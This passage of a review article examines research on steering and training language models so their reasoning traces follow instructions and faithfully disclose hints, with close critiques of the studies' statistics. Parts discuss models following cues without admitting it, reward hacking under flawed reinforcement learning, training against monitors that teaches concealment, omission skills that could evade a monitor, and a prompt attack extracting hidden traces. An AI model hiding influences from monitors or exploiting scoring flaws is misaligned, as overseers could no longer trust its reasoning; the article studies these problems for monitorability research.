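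In all three families of open-weight models, the probes almost perfectly identified the kind of reasoning the instruction demanded, even when the model then reasoned differently. Compliance was harder to predict. In the Olmo and Qwen3 models, probes for compliance did best in the middle and late layers. Tan and colleagues conclude that models encode the instruction but don't always act on it, and they describe the non-compliance as deliberate.

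The first half of this conclusion is plausible, but the probes are weak evidence that the models understood the instructions. The experiment used only three instructions, each with fixed wording, so a probe could identify them from traces of their vocabulary without detecting any concept of deduction or abduction. The evidence would be stronger if probes trained on one wording also worked on another.

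A probe can also predict compliance without detecting a decision to comply. In the prompting experiments, models followed about 97 per cent of instructions that suited the task and failed to follow about 72 per cent of those that did not. If a third of the instructions were suitable, a probe that detected only suitability would predict compliance correctly about 80 per cent of the time. To find signs of a decision, researchers would have to train probes on conflicting prompts alone, preferably from a single dataset.

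### Steering for compliance

Tan and colleagues then tried to make OLMo3-7B more compliant, choosing it because it had complied least. They steered it at layers 14 to 17 because the probes suggested that the middle layers encode the kind of reasoning. To build the steering vector, they sampled responses to the usual instructions and had the judge model label them. They paired a compliant response with a non-compliant one only if both had the same instruction and both were right or both wrong. Otherwise, the vector might have captured the difference between right and wrong answers.

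Steering increased compliance by up to 29 per cent, and larger multipliers had larger effects. Tan and colleagues do not say whether the 29 per cent is a rise in percentage points or a relative increase. Starting from the model's overall compliance rate of 39 per cent, the first would give 68 per cent and the second about 50. The effect was particularly clear on αNLI, the dataset of stories with a missing middle, when the instruction called for deduction or induction. The vector could therefore move the model away from the abductive reasoning that suits these questions.

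Accuracy did not reliably improve with compliance. When the instruction called for abduction, accuracy on αNLI fell as the multiplier rose, even though abduction was the type of reasoning suited to the task. Tan and colleagues found that the model was failing to follow the rest of the task, for example by not putting its answer inside the required tags. Since a program extracts the answer from those tags, some answers marked wrong may have been right. When the instruction called for deduction or induction, accuracy fell at first and then rose as compliance increased.

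A negative multiplier, which pushes the model away from compliance, improved accuracy under all three instructions and made the model more likely to answer without intermediate steps. Tan and colleagues suggest that this reduced the friction caused by conflicting reasoning. Based on their figures for OLMo3-7B without steering, there may be a simpler explanation.

| Dataset | Told to answer directly | Told to deduce | Told to use induction | Told to use abduction |
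|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI (stories) | 60.0% | 25.3% | 48.0% | 57.3% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.0% | 50.1% |
| SPR (number sequences) | 41.0% | 70.7% | 69.0% | 68.0% |

On the stories, this model did best when it didn't write out its reasoning, so anything that made it answer directly would tend to raise its accuracy, whether or not there was a conflict. If this is the explanation, negative steering should make the model worse on number sequences, where it needs to write out its reasoning. Tan and colleagues report steering results for this model only on the stories and the logic problems, so they do not test this prediction.

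### Obedience or a separate pattern of reasoning

Tan and colleagues claim that steering can separate patterns of reasoning from the data in which the model learned them, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They contrasted compliance with non-compliance, so the vector should represent the difference between following and not following an instruction. A vector for deduction itself would come from contrasting deductive traces with other traces, and it should make the model reason deductively even when the prompt doesn't mention deduction.

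The vector may also partly represent whether the model writes out its reasoning, if direct answers were common among the non-compliant responses. A direct answer complies with none of the three instructions, so it always counts as non-compliant. This explanation fits the finding that negative steering produced more direct answers. Part of the gain in compliance could then come from making the model show its steps, which gives it a chance to comply, rather than from changing how it reasons. Leaving direct answers out of the pairs would remove this problem.

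However, the vector doesn't seem to improve instruction-following in general. As the model followed the instruction about reasoning more closely, it became worse at following the one about answer tags. It may have given more weight to one part of the prompt and less to another, which would fit the argument that instructions compete for limited resources. Or the vector may have disrupted the format as a side effect, as with the second number in the example above.

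Researchers could test whether the vector separates a pattern from its content by building it from logic problems and applying it to stories, or by building it from familiar subjects and applying it to invented ones. They could also edit the steered traces, as Lanham and colleagues did with ordinary ones, to see whether the answers depend on them. Without that check, they couldn't rule out that steering only produces traces like the one in the parcel example, with abductive prose and an answer reached some other way.

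### Steering a model to mention a hint

Nguyen and colleagues tested steering for faithfulness, which they measured by cue acknowledgement. They gave Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B multiple-choice questions with a hint in favour of a wrong option. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, grading code that revealed it, or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA, the benchmark of graduate-level science. They used all four hints on GPQA but only the professor's opinion on the other two datasets.

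They built the steering vector in four ways:

| Vector | Construction |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | Subtract the average activation of traces that don't mention the hint from that of traces that do |
| Synthetic | Do the same with template responses written to mention or ignore the hint |
| Optimised for one hint | Adjust the vector until the model becomes likely to write text that acknowledges the hint |
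| Optimised in general | Do the same with a fixed text that only resolves to consider the hints in the problem |

They scaled every vector to length 1, multiplied it by 5, and added it at one layer. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they compared each steered trace with the same model's unsteered trace. For Gemma-3 12B, the contrastive vector had the following effects with the professor's hint. The last column includes a 90 per cent confidence interval.

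| Dataset | Traces that began to mention the hint | Traces that stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +0.26 ± 0.07 |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +0.10 ± 0.05 |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +0.06 ± 0.09 |

The gain on MMLU is large, but the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. Steering changed more than a third of the GPQA traces, with nearly as many changing in the wrong direction as in the right one. The GPQA gain averaged 0.07 over all four hints, mostly because of a gain of 0.18 with the message about unauthorised access.

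The smaller models gained little. Gemma-3 4B hardly changed on any dataset. Qwen-3.5 9B gained 0.05 with the professor's hint on GPQA and 0.06 with the grading code, but lost 0.02 with the metadata and 0.04 with the unauthorised access. Three models from two families are too few to establish whether steering works better in larger models. The differences between datasets are also hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer separately for each setting. They steered Gemma-3 12B at layer 10 for MMLU, layer 3 for BBH and layer 15 for GPQA.

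They chose each layer by training probes to predict acknowledgement and picking the layer whose probe was most accurate. Probe accuracy was a poor guide to where steering would work. Among the four hints on GPQA, Gemma-3 12B's probe was most accurate for the grading code, yet steering had the smallest effect for that hint (0.01). Like Nwadike and colleagues' puzzle, this suggests that a direction researchers can read information from isn't necessarily a good one for steering.

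### Whether the vector transfers

Nguyen and colleagues found little efficacy generalisation, as steering reliably increased acknowledgement in only one model. Transfer generalisation was broad. Where steering worked, the hint and dataset used to build the vector mattered little. In Qwen-3.5 9B, for example, vectors built with the professor's hint on MMLU and BBH had no benefit on those datasets but increased acknowledgement on GPQA.

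To measure this, the researchers applied each vector built in one setting to a different setting. They correlated its effect there with the effect of the vector built for that setting, and separately with its own effect in its original setting.

| Settings varied | Correlation with the effect of the new setting's own vector | Correlation with the vector's effect where it was built |
|---|---|---|
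| Four hints | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Three datasets | 0.97 | 0.22 |

The correlations in the first column are too high. Both effects were measured using the same questions and the same unsteered traces, so an unusual set of unsteered traces shifts both in the same direction. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on different halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets. Some of this fall is due to the smaller samples, and after a correction for noise, both results are consistent with perfect transfer. But the correction is imprecise for hints because the effects were small.

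The four ways of building a vector also worked about equally well. On MMLU, each increased Gemma-3 12B's acknowledgement by 0.24 to 0.28. This is useful in practice because the synthetic vector doesn't need sampled traces or a judge to label them.

These vectors do not all point along a single direction for faithfulness. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). For the professor's hint on GPQA, the contrastive and synthetic vectors had a similarity of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, but neither had a similarity above 0.04 with the optimised vectors, which had about the same effect. The vector built on BBH was almost unrelated to the one built on MMLU (0.04), yet it also worked on MMLU.

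Steering in several different directions can therefore make this model mention a hint. Each direction may activate the same later process in a different way. Or the model may already be close to mentioning the hint on MMLU, so that many disturbances would make it do so. Steering with random vectors of the same length would distinguish these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues report no such test.

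### Whether more mentions mean less hidden influence

A steered model might mention the cue more often because it relies on the cue more often. Acknowledgement would then rise without the traces becoming more faithful, and the answers would get worse. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues also measured cue use and hidden cue use.

For Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, the share of answers that matched the hint rose only from 32 to 35 per cent, while hidden cue use fell from 31 to 5 per cent of those answers. Overall acknowledgement rose from 62 to 89 per cent. Together, these rates give roughly the following for every 100 answers.

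| Answer and trace | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted option, hint mentioned | 22 | 33 |
| Hinted option, hint not mentioned | 10 | 2 |
| Another option, hint mentioned | 40 | 56 |
| Another option, hint not mentioned | 28 | 9 |

With steering, a monitor would miss the hint in 2 cases of apparent use instead of 10. But 16 of the 27 additional mentions are in traces where the model chose an option other than the hinted one. In some of these, the model may have seriously considered the hint and rejected it, which is worth reporting. In others, steering may have made the model mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning.

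The results were weaker elsewhere. With the professor's hint, hidden cue use in Gemma-3 12B fell from 33 to 23 per cent on BBH and from 39 to 37 per cent on GPQA. With the metadata hint on GPQA, hidden cue use rose from 33 to 46 per cent in Gemma-3 4B and from 36 to 50 per cent in Qwen-3.5 9B. Each of the metadata-hint figures comes from only about 50 to 100 answers, so the increases may be partly noise, but they are no reason to think steering is harmless when it fails.

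Steering had modest side effects. On average, it made 2 to 3 per cent more of the traces loop or become incoherent. Accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others. The largest fall, of 7 percentage points, was for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where steering increased acknowledgement most. All the labels come from one small judge model, GPT-5 nano, which Nguyen and colleagues did not check against human labels. This is a serious limitation, because Zaman and Srivastava's judge missed most real mentions. However, a judge's errors could produce the whole gain on MMLU only if they differed between steered and unsteered traces.

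Nguyen and colleagues found similar effects for multipliers between 2.5 and 7.5, but did not test a wide enough range to find the point where steering breaks down. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports such a point for a different behaviour, keeping to the content of a supplied document. Steering raised the share of Gemma-3 27B responses that kept to the document from 76 to 93 per cent, but in a finer test on fewer cases, the effect collapsed at about twice the best strength.

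### Why two measures of success disagree

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) reported more encouraging results a few months earlier. In reasoning models, steering recovered monitorability in up to 46 per cent of cases, with collateral effects below 5 per cent. Vectors built from text the model hadn't written worked about as well as those built from its own traces, which agrees with the later result for synthetic vectors.

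The 46 per cent figure isn't comparable with Nguyen and colleagues' gain of 0.26. Occhipinti and colleagues measured the share of initially unfaithful traces that steering fixed, and separately reported the traces it made worse. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the losses from the gains and divided by all traces. Their data can be used to calculate both measures for the same experiments.

| Model and setting | Share of silent traces that began to mention the hint | Share of acknowledging traces that stopped | Net change over all traces |
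|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU, professor's hint | 76% | 5% | +0.26 |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, professor's hint | 49% | 29% | +0.06 |
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA, average of four hints | 20% | 20% | −0.01 |

The last row shows how a recovery rate can mislead on its own. Steering "recovered" a fifth of the silent traces but lost a fifth of the others, so it had no benefit. Any random change to the traces would produce some recoveries. In the middle row, the recovery rate is slightly above 46 per cent, but the net gain could be due to chance.

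Occhipinti and colleagues' result looks better than the middle row because their collateral effects were small. If half of a model's traces were faithful to begin with, fixing 46 per cent of the unfaithful ones and spoiling 5 per cent of the faithful ones would raise the faithful share by about 0.21. If 80 per cent were already faithful, the gain would be only about 0.05. The net change therefore depends on the starting rate, while the recovery rate leaves out the faithful traces that were spoiled. Researchers should report both measures, along with the starting rate.

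### Steering the strategy within a trace

Other researchers have tried to steer more specific features of reasoning. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce content effects with conditional steering, in which the intervention depends on the model's activations for a given input. In principle, this suits content effects because the correction they need varies with the input. A model may need a push towards accepting a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, but towards rejecting an invalid one with a true conclusion. Reducing content effects is closer to separating reasoning from content than steering for compliance is, because a content effect is direct evidence that the two are mixed.

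Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, addressed the problem that an ordinary steering vector may contain several behaviours at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large stock:

activation ≈ constant + Σ (strength of feature i × direction of feature i)

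One sparse autoencoder had 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, and allowed only 50 features to be active at a time. This limit tends to give each feature a single meaning, so a researcher can add one feature's direction to the activations without adding the others.

Finding the right feature is the difficult part. Fang and colleagues studied five strategies: restating the problem, planning the next steps, going back to correct a mistake, checking a result by another method, and exploring a supposition. They first kept only features that made words typical of a strategy more likely, which eliminated more than 99 per cent of the features. They then tried each remaining feature on 50 traces from old mathematics competitions and chose the one that worked best.

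In the main test, they interrupted a reasoning model's trace, added the chosen feature for the next 512 tokens, and asked three judge models whether the steered continuation showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered one. The figures below are averages over two 8-billion-parameter models and the five strategies.

| Method | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the strategy's typical words more likely | 41% | 49% |
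| Insert an instruction into the trace | 43% | 51% |
| Ordinary steering vector | 62% | 72% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 76% | 87% |

One example shows why promoting certain words isn't enough to change a model's approach. A model was checking values of m one at a time. Making the word "another" more likely led it to write about trying another number and carry on as before. With the sparse-autoencoder feature, it looked for another approach and considered a known formula for generating primes.

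The judges only compared two continuations, and one that differed at random would sometimes win, so success rates of 76 and 87 per cent don't mean that the model followed the chosen strategy that often. But the large differences between methods are hard to explain by chance. The features seem to generalise well, since Fang and colleagues selected them on mathematics and they worked at least as well on science. All four methods did better on science, perhaps because the traces were about half as long.

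Controlling the strategy also helped models correct mistakes. Fang and colleagues took wrong answers, added the word "wait" to make the model continue, and trained a separate program to choose a strategy for each problem. A version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected 33 per cent of its errors on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 21 per cent when it continued without steering. On harder problems from AIME, it corrected 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Across models and datasets, steering corrected about 7 percentage points more of the errors. The test included only wrong answers, so this figure doesn't measure the improvement in overall accuracy. A user who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to steer right answers too, and might make some of them wrong.

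### Stress tests

Researchers often choose a steering strength that works well in the setting they test, but someone using steering in a product would have to choose it in advance. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) selects one strength for each method and keeps it fixed. It uses multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal and hallucination, and mostly tests older models. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether reasoning traces are faithful.

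Ding and colleagues required a steering method to control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep working when the prompt changed. For refusal, they tried two methods on each of four models. All eight combinations failed the control test, and only one passed the robustness test. The control failures are partly due to strict thresholds. Contrastive activation addition raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on refusal questions from 66 to 78 per cent, which wasn't enough to pass.

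The robustness results are less informative than they look. For each change to the prompt, Ding and colleagues divided the average probability of the intended answer by its value on ordinary prompts, then judged each method by its lowest ratio. For contrastive activation addition, the lowest ratio always came from Base64, which encodes text as an unreadable string of letters and digits.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Base64 prompt | Share retained | Robust? |
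|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | No |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 | No |
| Gemma-7B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 | Yes |

With Base64, every model's probability was close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing between two options. The models may have been unable to read the question. Gemma-7B passed because its probability on ordinary prompts was the lowest of the four, so it fell the least, even though steering had raised it the most (from 0.42 to 0.58). The milder changes are better evidence because the models can still read the prompt. When the prompt gave the model a role to play, the probability of the intended answer changed by between −0.15 and +0.13 across models, methods and the two behaviours. The effect of steering therefore depends considerably on the surrounding prompt.

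*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested steering on tasks closer to practical use. The benchmark covers format instructions, the length and accuracy of reasoning, safety, and agents that use tools over several turns. For format instructions, Cai and colleagues collected 2,028 questions. They used half to build vectors by comparing prompts with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", then tested whether a vector could replace its instruction on new questions.

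Across three models, ordinary prompting beat every steering method at following instructions and at completing the follow-up to a decision about a tool. With Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored 42 per cent on deciding whether to use a tool, ask for more information or decline, slightly above the 40.5 per cent for prompting. On the follow-up, it scored 16.25 per cent and prompting scored 24.5 per cent, so a test of the decision alone would have missed this weakness. Steering sometimes improved reasoning on problems like those used to build the steering vector, but the gains did not consistently carry over to other kinds of problem.

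Fang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with steering well ahead of inserted instructions. The tasks may explain the difference. Models usually follow instructions to write in lowercase or in one sentence, so steering can add little. They are much worse at following instructions about their reasoning traces, as Kwon and colleagues' benchmark showed, so steering has more room to help. A direct test would compare prompting, steering and both together on the same instructions, applied once to the trace and once to the answer.

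## Training for control, faithfulness and transfer

Unlike activation steering, training has lasting effects, including any harm it does. Yakovleva and colleagues trained a model to follow format instructions in its reasoning trace with little loss in mathematical performance. Other researchers have trained models to keep private details out of their traces, to transfer reasoning from abstract puzzles to ordinary language, and to disclose what influenced their answers.

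### Following instructions in the trace

Reasoning models often copy names, passwords and other private details into their reasoning traces, even when told not to. Hiding the trace doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker can sometimes slip in an instruction that makes the model repeat its trace in the answer. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (released February 2026, later revised), Puerto and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to follow instructions in general while reasoning will also obey an instruction to keep something private.

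The training examples began as DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school mathematics problems. Each solution was paired with a random instruction, and GPT-OSS-120B rewrote the reasoning trace to follow it. Some instructions set the format (a bullet-point plan, a dialogue), some the style (the voice of Albert Einstein), and some the type of reasoning (deduction, induction, elimination). The final answer did not change. This produced 1,000 examples, and two larger sets added instructions about the answer.

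In these examples, DeepSeek-R1 found the answer in its own way and GPT-OSS-120B wrote the deduction afterwards, so the required type of reasoning played no part in finding the answer. A model trained on them could learn to reason deductively, or only to write as if it had, as in the parcel case. The tests don't distinguish between the two, because they contain only instructions that a program can check, such as format and length. The study therefore doesn't show whether training gives the control over inference that Tan and colleagues want.

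Puerto and colleagues trained six models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra parameters that a program can load or unload without changing the original ones. The adapters that most improved the trace made the answer much less compliant, so the researchers loaded one adapter while the model wrote its trace and swapped it for another before the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Compliance is the share of IFEval's instructions that the model followed, and the last column is the share of MathIF problems it solved.

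| Version of Qwen3-8B | Trace compliance | Answer compliance | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.33% | 86.99% | 40.96% |
| Trace adapter throughout | 76.26% | 47.48% | 16.57% |
| Answer adapter throughout | 37.95% | 84.65% | 40.96% |
| Trace adapter, then answer adapter | 76.26% | 86.15% | 22.89% |

The swap kept the whole gain in trace compliance and restored nearly all of the answer's compliance. The answer adapter may not have caused this recovery, because by itself it made the model slightly worse at following instructions than the original. Unloading the trace adapter and letting the original model write the answer might have worked as well. The method also failed for the largest Phi-4 model, whose trace compliance on IFEval rose only from 42 to 47 per cent while its answer compliance fell from 92 to 66 per cent.

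### Privacy and its price

None of the training examples concerned privacy, so the privacy tests measure transfer to a new kind of instruction. In PasswordEval, the model may reveal a piece of information only to a user who gives the right password. It must not write the password anywhere or put the protected information in its trace. PEEP uses real chatbot conversations, and the model must not repeat the private details they contain. The privacy score is 100 per cent minus the leak rate.

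The largest gain was 51.9 points, from 41.2 to 93.1 per cent, for Qwen3-14B on PasswordEval. Nearly all of this gain came from fewer leaks in the reasoning trace, since the model's answers had hardly leaked before training. The average gain across the six models was about 22 points on each benchmark, but the smallest model's PasswordEval score fell by about 20 points. Each prompt included a worked example of the task, which may have helped, but the untrained models were given it too.

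The benefit is less clear for users who never see the trace. PEEP's overall score averages the trace and the answer, so a large gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Five of the six models leaked more in their answers after training. But when Puerto and colleagues used an attack that asks the model to repeat its trace, training improved the privacy of the answers by 3.5 points on average, and significantly in three of the six models.

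Accuracy on MathIF fell by 14 to 19 percentage points in all six models. Across the versions Puerto and colleagues tested, trace compliance and accuracy had a correlation of −0.65, which they take as confirmation of an inherent trade-off between following instructions and reasoning. This conclusion is too strong, because the same training raised compliance and lowered accuracy. The two would be correlated even if the harm came from something else in the training, such as imitating another model's rewritten solutions to easy problems. Yakovleva and colleagues' model likewise lost far more accuracy in mathematics when trained to imitate another model's traces than when trained on its own traces with small corrections, although their test contained no instructions about the trace. Puerto and colleagues themselves suggest that their small training set caused overfitting and that larger training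 runs might reduce the loss.

Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning against a monitor can teach a model to disguise its misbehaviour, and Korbak and colleagues had warned that pressure on the style and format of traces may make them less reliable. Puerto and colleagues therefore used only supervised fine-tuning, did not train against a monitor, and rewarded obedience to the user rather than the absence of suspicious behaviour. This avoids the best-known cause of concealment, but they did not test whether monitors could still read the traces.

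Qwen3-14B released the protected information to 83 per cent of users who gave the right password, while its traces rarely contained the secrets, so it must often have checked the password without writing it down. The user had asked for this, and a model can honestly report in its trace that the password matched without quoting it. But there is some reason to worry, because the ability to leave out something the answer depends on would also help a model evade a monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues found that models good at adding and restyling text tended to be worse at omission. Here, training on format, style and type of reasoning improved omission as well, so the different kinds of control may be less independent than that comparison suggested.

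### Learning from abstract puzzles

Cao and colleagues trained for generalisation. They wanted to know whether a model that practises deduction, induction or abduction on symbols alone gets better at problems in ordinary language. They used one type of puzzle for each:

- For deduction, the model finds truth values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true.
- For induction, it continues a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The pattern is to double, subtract 4, double and add 3, so the next number is 106.
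- For abduction, it supposes that a goal is true and works back through a set of rules to what would have to be true for the goal to follow.

Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on more than 140,000 traces that two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, generated for about 16,500 puzzles. They used four training methods. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, LoRA trains an adapter, and up-scaling inserts new layers and trains only those. Upcycling adds a second copy of part of a layer and a small router that chooses between the copies, so that new skills needn't overwrite old ones.

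The tests in ordinary language were True Detective (detective puzzles), αNLI (stories), FOLIO (logic problems), RECV (claims) and WinoWhy (judging whether a proposed reason is a good one). Before training, the Llama model averaged 55.4 per cent on them and the Qwen model 68.4 per cent. The table gives the averages after training on traces written by Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | Llama, deduction | Llama, induction | Llama, abduction | Qwen, deduction | Qwen, induction | Qwen, abduction |
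|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 57.5% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 65.1% | 62.9% | 67.4% |
| LoRA | 57.8% | 53.6% | 55.6% | 64.3% | 57.5% | 64.2% |
| Up-scaling | 58.7% | 57.6% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 61.7% |
| Upcycling | 48.9% | 55.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 69.3% |

Eight of the twelve Llama results beat the untrained model, but only three of the twelve Qwen results do, all with upcycling and all by less than two points. The headline gain of 14.6 points is much larger because it comes from one test in one setting. The Llama model rose from 48.6 to 63.2 per cent on WinoWhy after full fine-tuning on Qwen3-30B's abductive traces. Another version of the same model fell to 20.9 per cent on that test. There were 320 results to choose from, covering two students, two teachers, four sets of traces (one mixed all three types), four methods and five tests.

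RECV gives better evidence of transfer. 28 of the 32 versions trained with traces from Llama-3.3-70B improved on it, although the training puzzles contained no claims, evidence or facts about the world. Something in the traces therefore carried over to ordinary language.

It is doubtful that what transferred was a pattern of inference. Cao and colleagues discarded very short traces but kept those with wrong answers. One teacher, Llama-3.3-70B, solved only 33 per cent of the deductive test puzzles, so most of its deductive training traces probably ended in a wrong answer. The other, Qwen3-30B, solved 82 per cent. Yet after deductive training, the Llama student's best average was higher with the Llama teacher (58.7 per cent) than with the Qwen teacher (54.8 per cent). Cao and colleagues suggest that a student learns better from a teacher whose style resembles its own. If so, part of what transferred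 may have been a way of setting out a problem rather than valid deduction.

The gains also didn't match the type of reasoning the tests call for. αNLI suits abduction, but both students did better on it after inductive than abductive training. Cao and colleagues found that deductive training generally helped most, and they think deduction is the most transferable skill. This ranking is fairly weak for the Llama student, which averaged 59.2 per cent after abductive training with the Qwen teacher, higher than after any deductive training in the table.

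One of their examples supports the hope of separating reasoning from content better than the average results do. A FOLIO problem includes the false premise that Antarctica is on the South Shetland Islands. Before training on deduction, the Qwen model relied on real-world geography. After training, it wrote that the premise might be wrong but had to be accepted, and it got the problem right.

A judge model compared only the final answers with the correct ones, so the study did not measure control or faithfulness. It did not test whether a model trained on deduction reasoned deductively about the stories, whether it could do so on request, or whether its answers depended on its reasoning traces.

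### Admitting the influence of a cue

Training for faithfulness usually means training for disclosure. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents verbalization fine-tuning, a method meant to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions from MMLU with a cue towards a wrong option, and looked for cases where the cue changed the answer but the trace didn't mention its influence. For each case, Claude 4 Sonnet made small edits to the trace that the model had written without the cue, so that it mentioned the cue's influence and ended in the cued answer. For example, the model had argued for option C in a question about a state law on trade with Cuba. The edited trace said that an earlier response had pointed to option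 B and that this was now influencing the analysis, then chose B. The researchers then trained the model on the edited traces.

The model then went through a deliberately flawed round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it on 90 per cent of the questions for choosing the wrong option that the cue suggested. The reward depended only on the answer, so admitting the cue did not increase it. Turpin and colleagues compared their method with no preparation and with training that teaches a model to ignore cues. Undetected use is the share of all responses in which the cue determined the answer and the trace didn't admit it. Hidden cue use is a share of the matching answers only, so the two measures aren't comparable. The figures are for the five cues that the preparation did not include.

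| Preparation | Admits the cue, before RL | Admits the cue, after RL | Undetected use, before RL | Undetected use, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Training to disclose cues | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

Reinforcement learning taught all three models to follow the cue at least 99 per cent of the time, but they differed in what their traces disclosed. Before this stage, training to ignore cues looked like the best method because the model rarely followed them. It was the worst method afterwards, because the model now followed cues but still tended not to mention them.

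The rise from 43 to 94 per cent is the most interesting result because nothing rewarded it directly. If a model already tended to discuss the cue on the way to the cued answer, reinforcement learning would have strengthened that habit, whereas in an ordinary model it would have strengthened the habit of following the cue silently. The result is what Turpin and colleagues had hoped for, and it is some evidence that the admissions had become part of how the model reached its answers.

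Disclosure carried over to new cues, but these were fairly similar to the training cues. In a stricter test, three of the cues were also absent from the reinforcement learning. The model disclosed its use of these three cues 74 per cent of the time. Its rate of undetected use was 15 per cent, compared with 63 and 66 per cent for the other two models. Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 73 to 70 per cent after the disclosure training. It was about 63 per cent after reinforcement learning, close to the 65 per cent of the model with no preparation.

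A model can also report cues that didn't affect its answer. Before reinforcement learning, the trained model correctly didn't mention an untrained cue in 97 per cent of cases where the cue made no difference. Late in reinforcement learning, it mentioned the cue almost every time. Its reports also became less informative. Early ones often gave both the cued answer and the answer the model would otherwise have chosen, whereas later ones often just noted a hint that the answer was C. A monitor can still flag such a report, but can't tell from it how much the hint affected the answer.

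### Traces that predict behaviour

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a reward that should discourage a model from omitting a cue's effect on its answer or reporting an effect the cue didn't have. A second language model, the simulator, reads a question with a cue, along with the first model's trace and answer, and predicts how the first model would answer without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

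When a trace fails, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence explicitly, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model can still defer to a professor's opinion, as long as its trace lets a reader predict that it would.

In one of their examples, an ethical question, a woman had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and the user suggested that this was acceptable. The model gave the answer the user preferred both before and after training. Before training, the trace mentioned the user's opinion but contained no sign that it affected the answer. After training, the trace contained an argument that eating the doughnut was wrong, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A measure that counts any mention of the cue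 as acknowledgement would have missed this improvement.

The main measure combines recall, the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detects, with the false-alarm rate:

score = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A model that always reports following the cue has perfect recall but a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent, so it scores zero. For GPT-OSS-120B, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with a false-alarm rate below 3 per cent. Accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 points. Asking the model to reason faithfully was much less effective, even when the prompt described the test.

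How far the gains transferred depended on the type of cue. The next table gives scores on MMLU questions.

| Model and cues | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained cues | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained cues | 35% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues in favour of an option | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues against an option | 53% | 57% |

A smaller GPT-OSS model, trained on MMLU, also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, remained difficult. Hase and Potts suggest that this is because language models handle negation poorly. Learning to admit that a hint led it to choose an option may not teach a model to admit that a hint led it to avoid one.

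They also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of a mixture of minerals. This raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, predictions from the answer alone improved as well, so the trace wasn't responsible for the gain. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU, and training on cues did not transfer to general changes, or the reverse. This suggests that the models learned to report certain influences rather than their reasoning in general, since a general ability would be expected to transfer to some extent. The narrower skill is still useful for monitoring.

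In a direct comparison, Hase and Potts's method raised the score by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. Turpin and colleagues saw their largest effect only after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following cues, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### When only the text changes

All of these methods reward traces with certain properties or train the model to imitate them. A model can often learn to write such traces without changing how it chooses its answer. Suppose a task contains a hint at a wrong answer that the scoring accepts. Using the hint always earns 1 point, and honest work earns 0.5 on average. A developer then gives traces that admit using the hint either a penalty of 0.8 or a bonus of 0.3.

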